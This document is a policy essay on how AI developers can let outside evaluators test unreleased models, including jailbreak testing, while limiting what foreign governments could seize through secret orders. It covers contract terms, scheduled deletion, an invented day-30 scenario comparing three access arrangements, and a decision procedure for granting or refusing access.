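A contract with a tester doesn't bind the tester's government. In *Schrems II*, the EU's Court of Justice noted that standard contractual clauses can't bind foreign authorities, because those authorities aren't parties to them (Mayer Brown, 2020). The European Data Protection Board later advised that "contractual and organizational measures alone will generally not overcome access" by public authorities (quoted in National Law Review). The advice concerned personal data, but a tester's promise to keep a jailbreak secret has the same limitation.

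Contract terms are still useful against many ordinary demands. A duty to give notice works for most American grand jury subpoenas. A duty to challenge improper demands helps where a judge will hear the challenge. The developer should offer to pay the legal costs, since a small non-profit might otherwise give in. A duty to delete material on a schedule protects against every kind of demand that arrives later.

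A clause requiring the tester to notify the developer of a government demand fails when the law requires the tester to keep that demand secret. The tester must then either break its contract or commit a crime, and will probably obey the law. Under terms like OpenAI's, its silence may not even breach the contract.

A statute can override a tester's contractual promise, as section 19 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism Act does. Officials may also bypass the tester and seek the data from its cloud host. DataGuidance's *EU* (2021) notes that the EDPB, in its final advice, recognises that contractual protection can be ineffective where laws let authorities take data without the recipient's involvement.

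Some companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if they receive one. A developer could ask a tester for such a statement every month. But a government might treat the tester's silence as an unlawful disclosure, and a frightened tester might keep signing the statement after receiving an order.

The developer is safer relying on contract terms that protect it even if the tester has to keep a government order secret. For example, the contract could make the tester's access key expire every Friday unless the developer renews it, and require the tester to use storage that deletes files automatically.

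### What testers remember and report

Deleting files on a schedule does not remove what testers remember. A researcher who has spent a week finding a way past a model's safeguards can perhaps explain it in a few sentences. Some laws, including China's National Intelligence Law, let officers question people as well as take files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They could also reveal it to an official in conversation.

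Testers also have to report what they find, or there would be no reason to test. The developer needs enough detail to fix each flaw, and a government tester has to inform its own government too. The UK government says that AISI's findings feed into its engagement with "national security partners and international counterparts". If a contract stopped AISI from telling ministers about a serious danger, Britain would lose one of its main reasons for paying for the tests.

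The developer can negotiate how much detail each reader gets. Its own engineers need the exact steps of an attack, but ministers may need to know only which safeguard failed, how much effort it took to break and whether the developer has fixed it. Fixing a flaw quickly is the best protection against what researchers remember about it, but they will still know what the model can do.

### A secret order on day 30

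Suppose a private evaluator abroad tests an unreleased model for ten days with its cyber safeguards off. The developer plans to release the model on day 45. On day 30, officials serve the evaluator with a secret order for everything it has or can open, including any access to the model. All the numbers are invented.

With ordinary API access, the evaluator runs 200 exercises a day and keeps all 2,000 transcripts for 90 days. Its key works until the release. It reports six flaws, including one it finds on day 20 while rereading old transcripts.

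With limited API access, the evaluator runs the same exercises, but its API key expires at the end of day 10. It deletes each transcript after seven days, except for 50 that support its findings. It encrypts those, and by day 17 only the developer has the decryption key. The evaluator reports only five flaws because it no longer has the transcripts that would have revealed the sixth.

The evaluator can't use its own test network at the developer's office. It runs 800 exercises, reports four flaws and takes home a short summary.

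By day 30 the developer has fixed every reported flaw except the one from day 20 and another that is hard to repair. The evaluator finds the hard-to-repair flaw under all three arrangements.

| What the order yields on day 30 | Ordinary API access | Limited API access | Developer's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable transcripts | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Encrypted transcripts | 0 | 50, unreadable without the developer's key | 0 |
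| Live access to the model | Up to 15 days, unless the developer notices | None | None |
| Written accounts of flaws | 6, with working steps | 5, in outline | 4, in outline |
| Reported flaws still open | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under every arrangement, officials could also question the staff about any unfixed flaws, if the law allowed it. If the tester were a government body, other parts of government might get the same material just by asking.

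The limits on API access cause the testers to miss one flaw out of six, but the limits also keep the officials from getting readable transcripts or using the model, which seems a good exchange. Moving the test to the developer's office causes the testers to miss another flaw and, on day 30, keeps only 50 files from the officials, all of them unreadable to anyone abroad. The developer's own government could also demand the 800 transcripts that remain at the office.

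Testing at the developer's office looks better than limited API access if the order arrives during the test. At the end of day 7, an evaluator using the API would have all 1,400 transcripts made so far and a key that works for three more days. An evaluator at the office would have no files to hand over. A visit is therefore worthwhile mainly when the tester's government is likely to act quickly and the transcripts could do serious damage.

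### Grant, grant with conditions, or refuse

A developer can decide in the following order:

1. Check whether its home government forbids this tester to use this model. If so, the developer should apply for a licence or refuse.
2. List what the tester would hold and trace which governments could obtain it. If everything is public, or would be harmless by the time anyone could demand it, grant access.
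3. Judge whether any of those governments is likely to use its power on the remaining material. The EDPB lets companies send personal data without extra protection if they can demonstrate, with documents, that they have no reason to expect the authorities to apply a problematic law to it. A developer can reasonably grant access on the same basis.
4. For anything still at risk, choose the arrangement that protects it at the least cost to the test. If the tester accepts, grant access with those conditions.
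5. If something dangerous would remain exposed, refuse the part of the test that creates it and offer the rest, such as a version with full safeguards. Refuse everything only if no useful test is left. The EDPB's advice on personal data is similar: if no measure is sufficient, Lexgo explains, the company must avoid, suspend or end the transfer and document its assessment.

A refusal should contain enough facts for the tester, or an outsider, to show that it is mistaken:

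- the version of the model and the kind of access refused
- the material the developer fears losing, and how long it would stay sensitive
- the government concerned, the article of its law, and the company, person or server that gives it a hold on the tester
- the arrangements the developer considered, and why each would fail
- any order or request from the developer's own government, as far as the developer may reveal it
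- other testers it has accepted under the same law, and how they differ
- the date on which it will reconsider.

A tester can do little to address a developer's concern if the developer cites only "foreign surveillance laws" when refusing access. But if the developer writes that Chinese officers could use Article 16 of the National Intelligence Law to take transcripts from the tester's Beijing office, the tester can offer to run the test from London and keep nothing in Beijing. The developer would then have to accept the offer or explain what risk remains.
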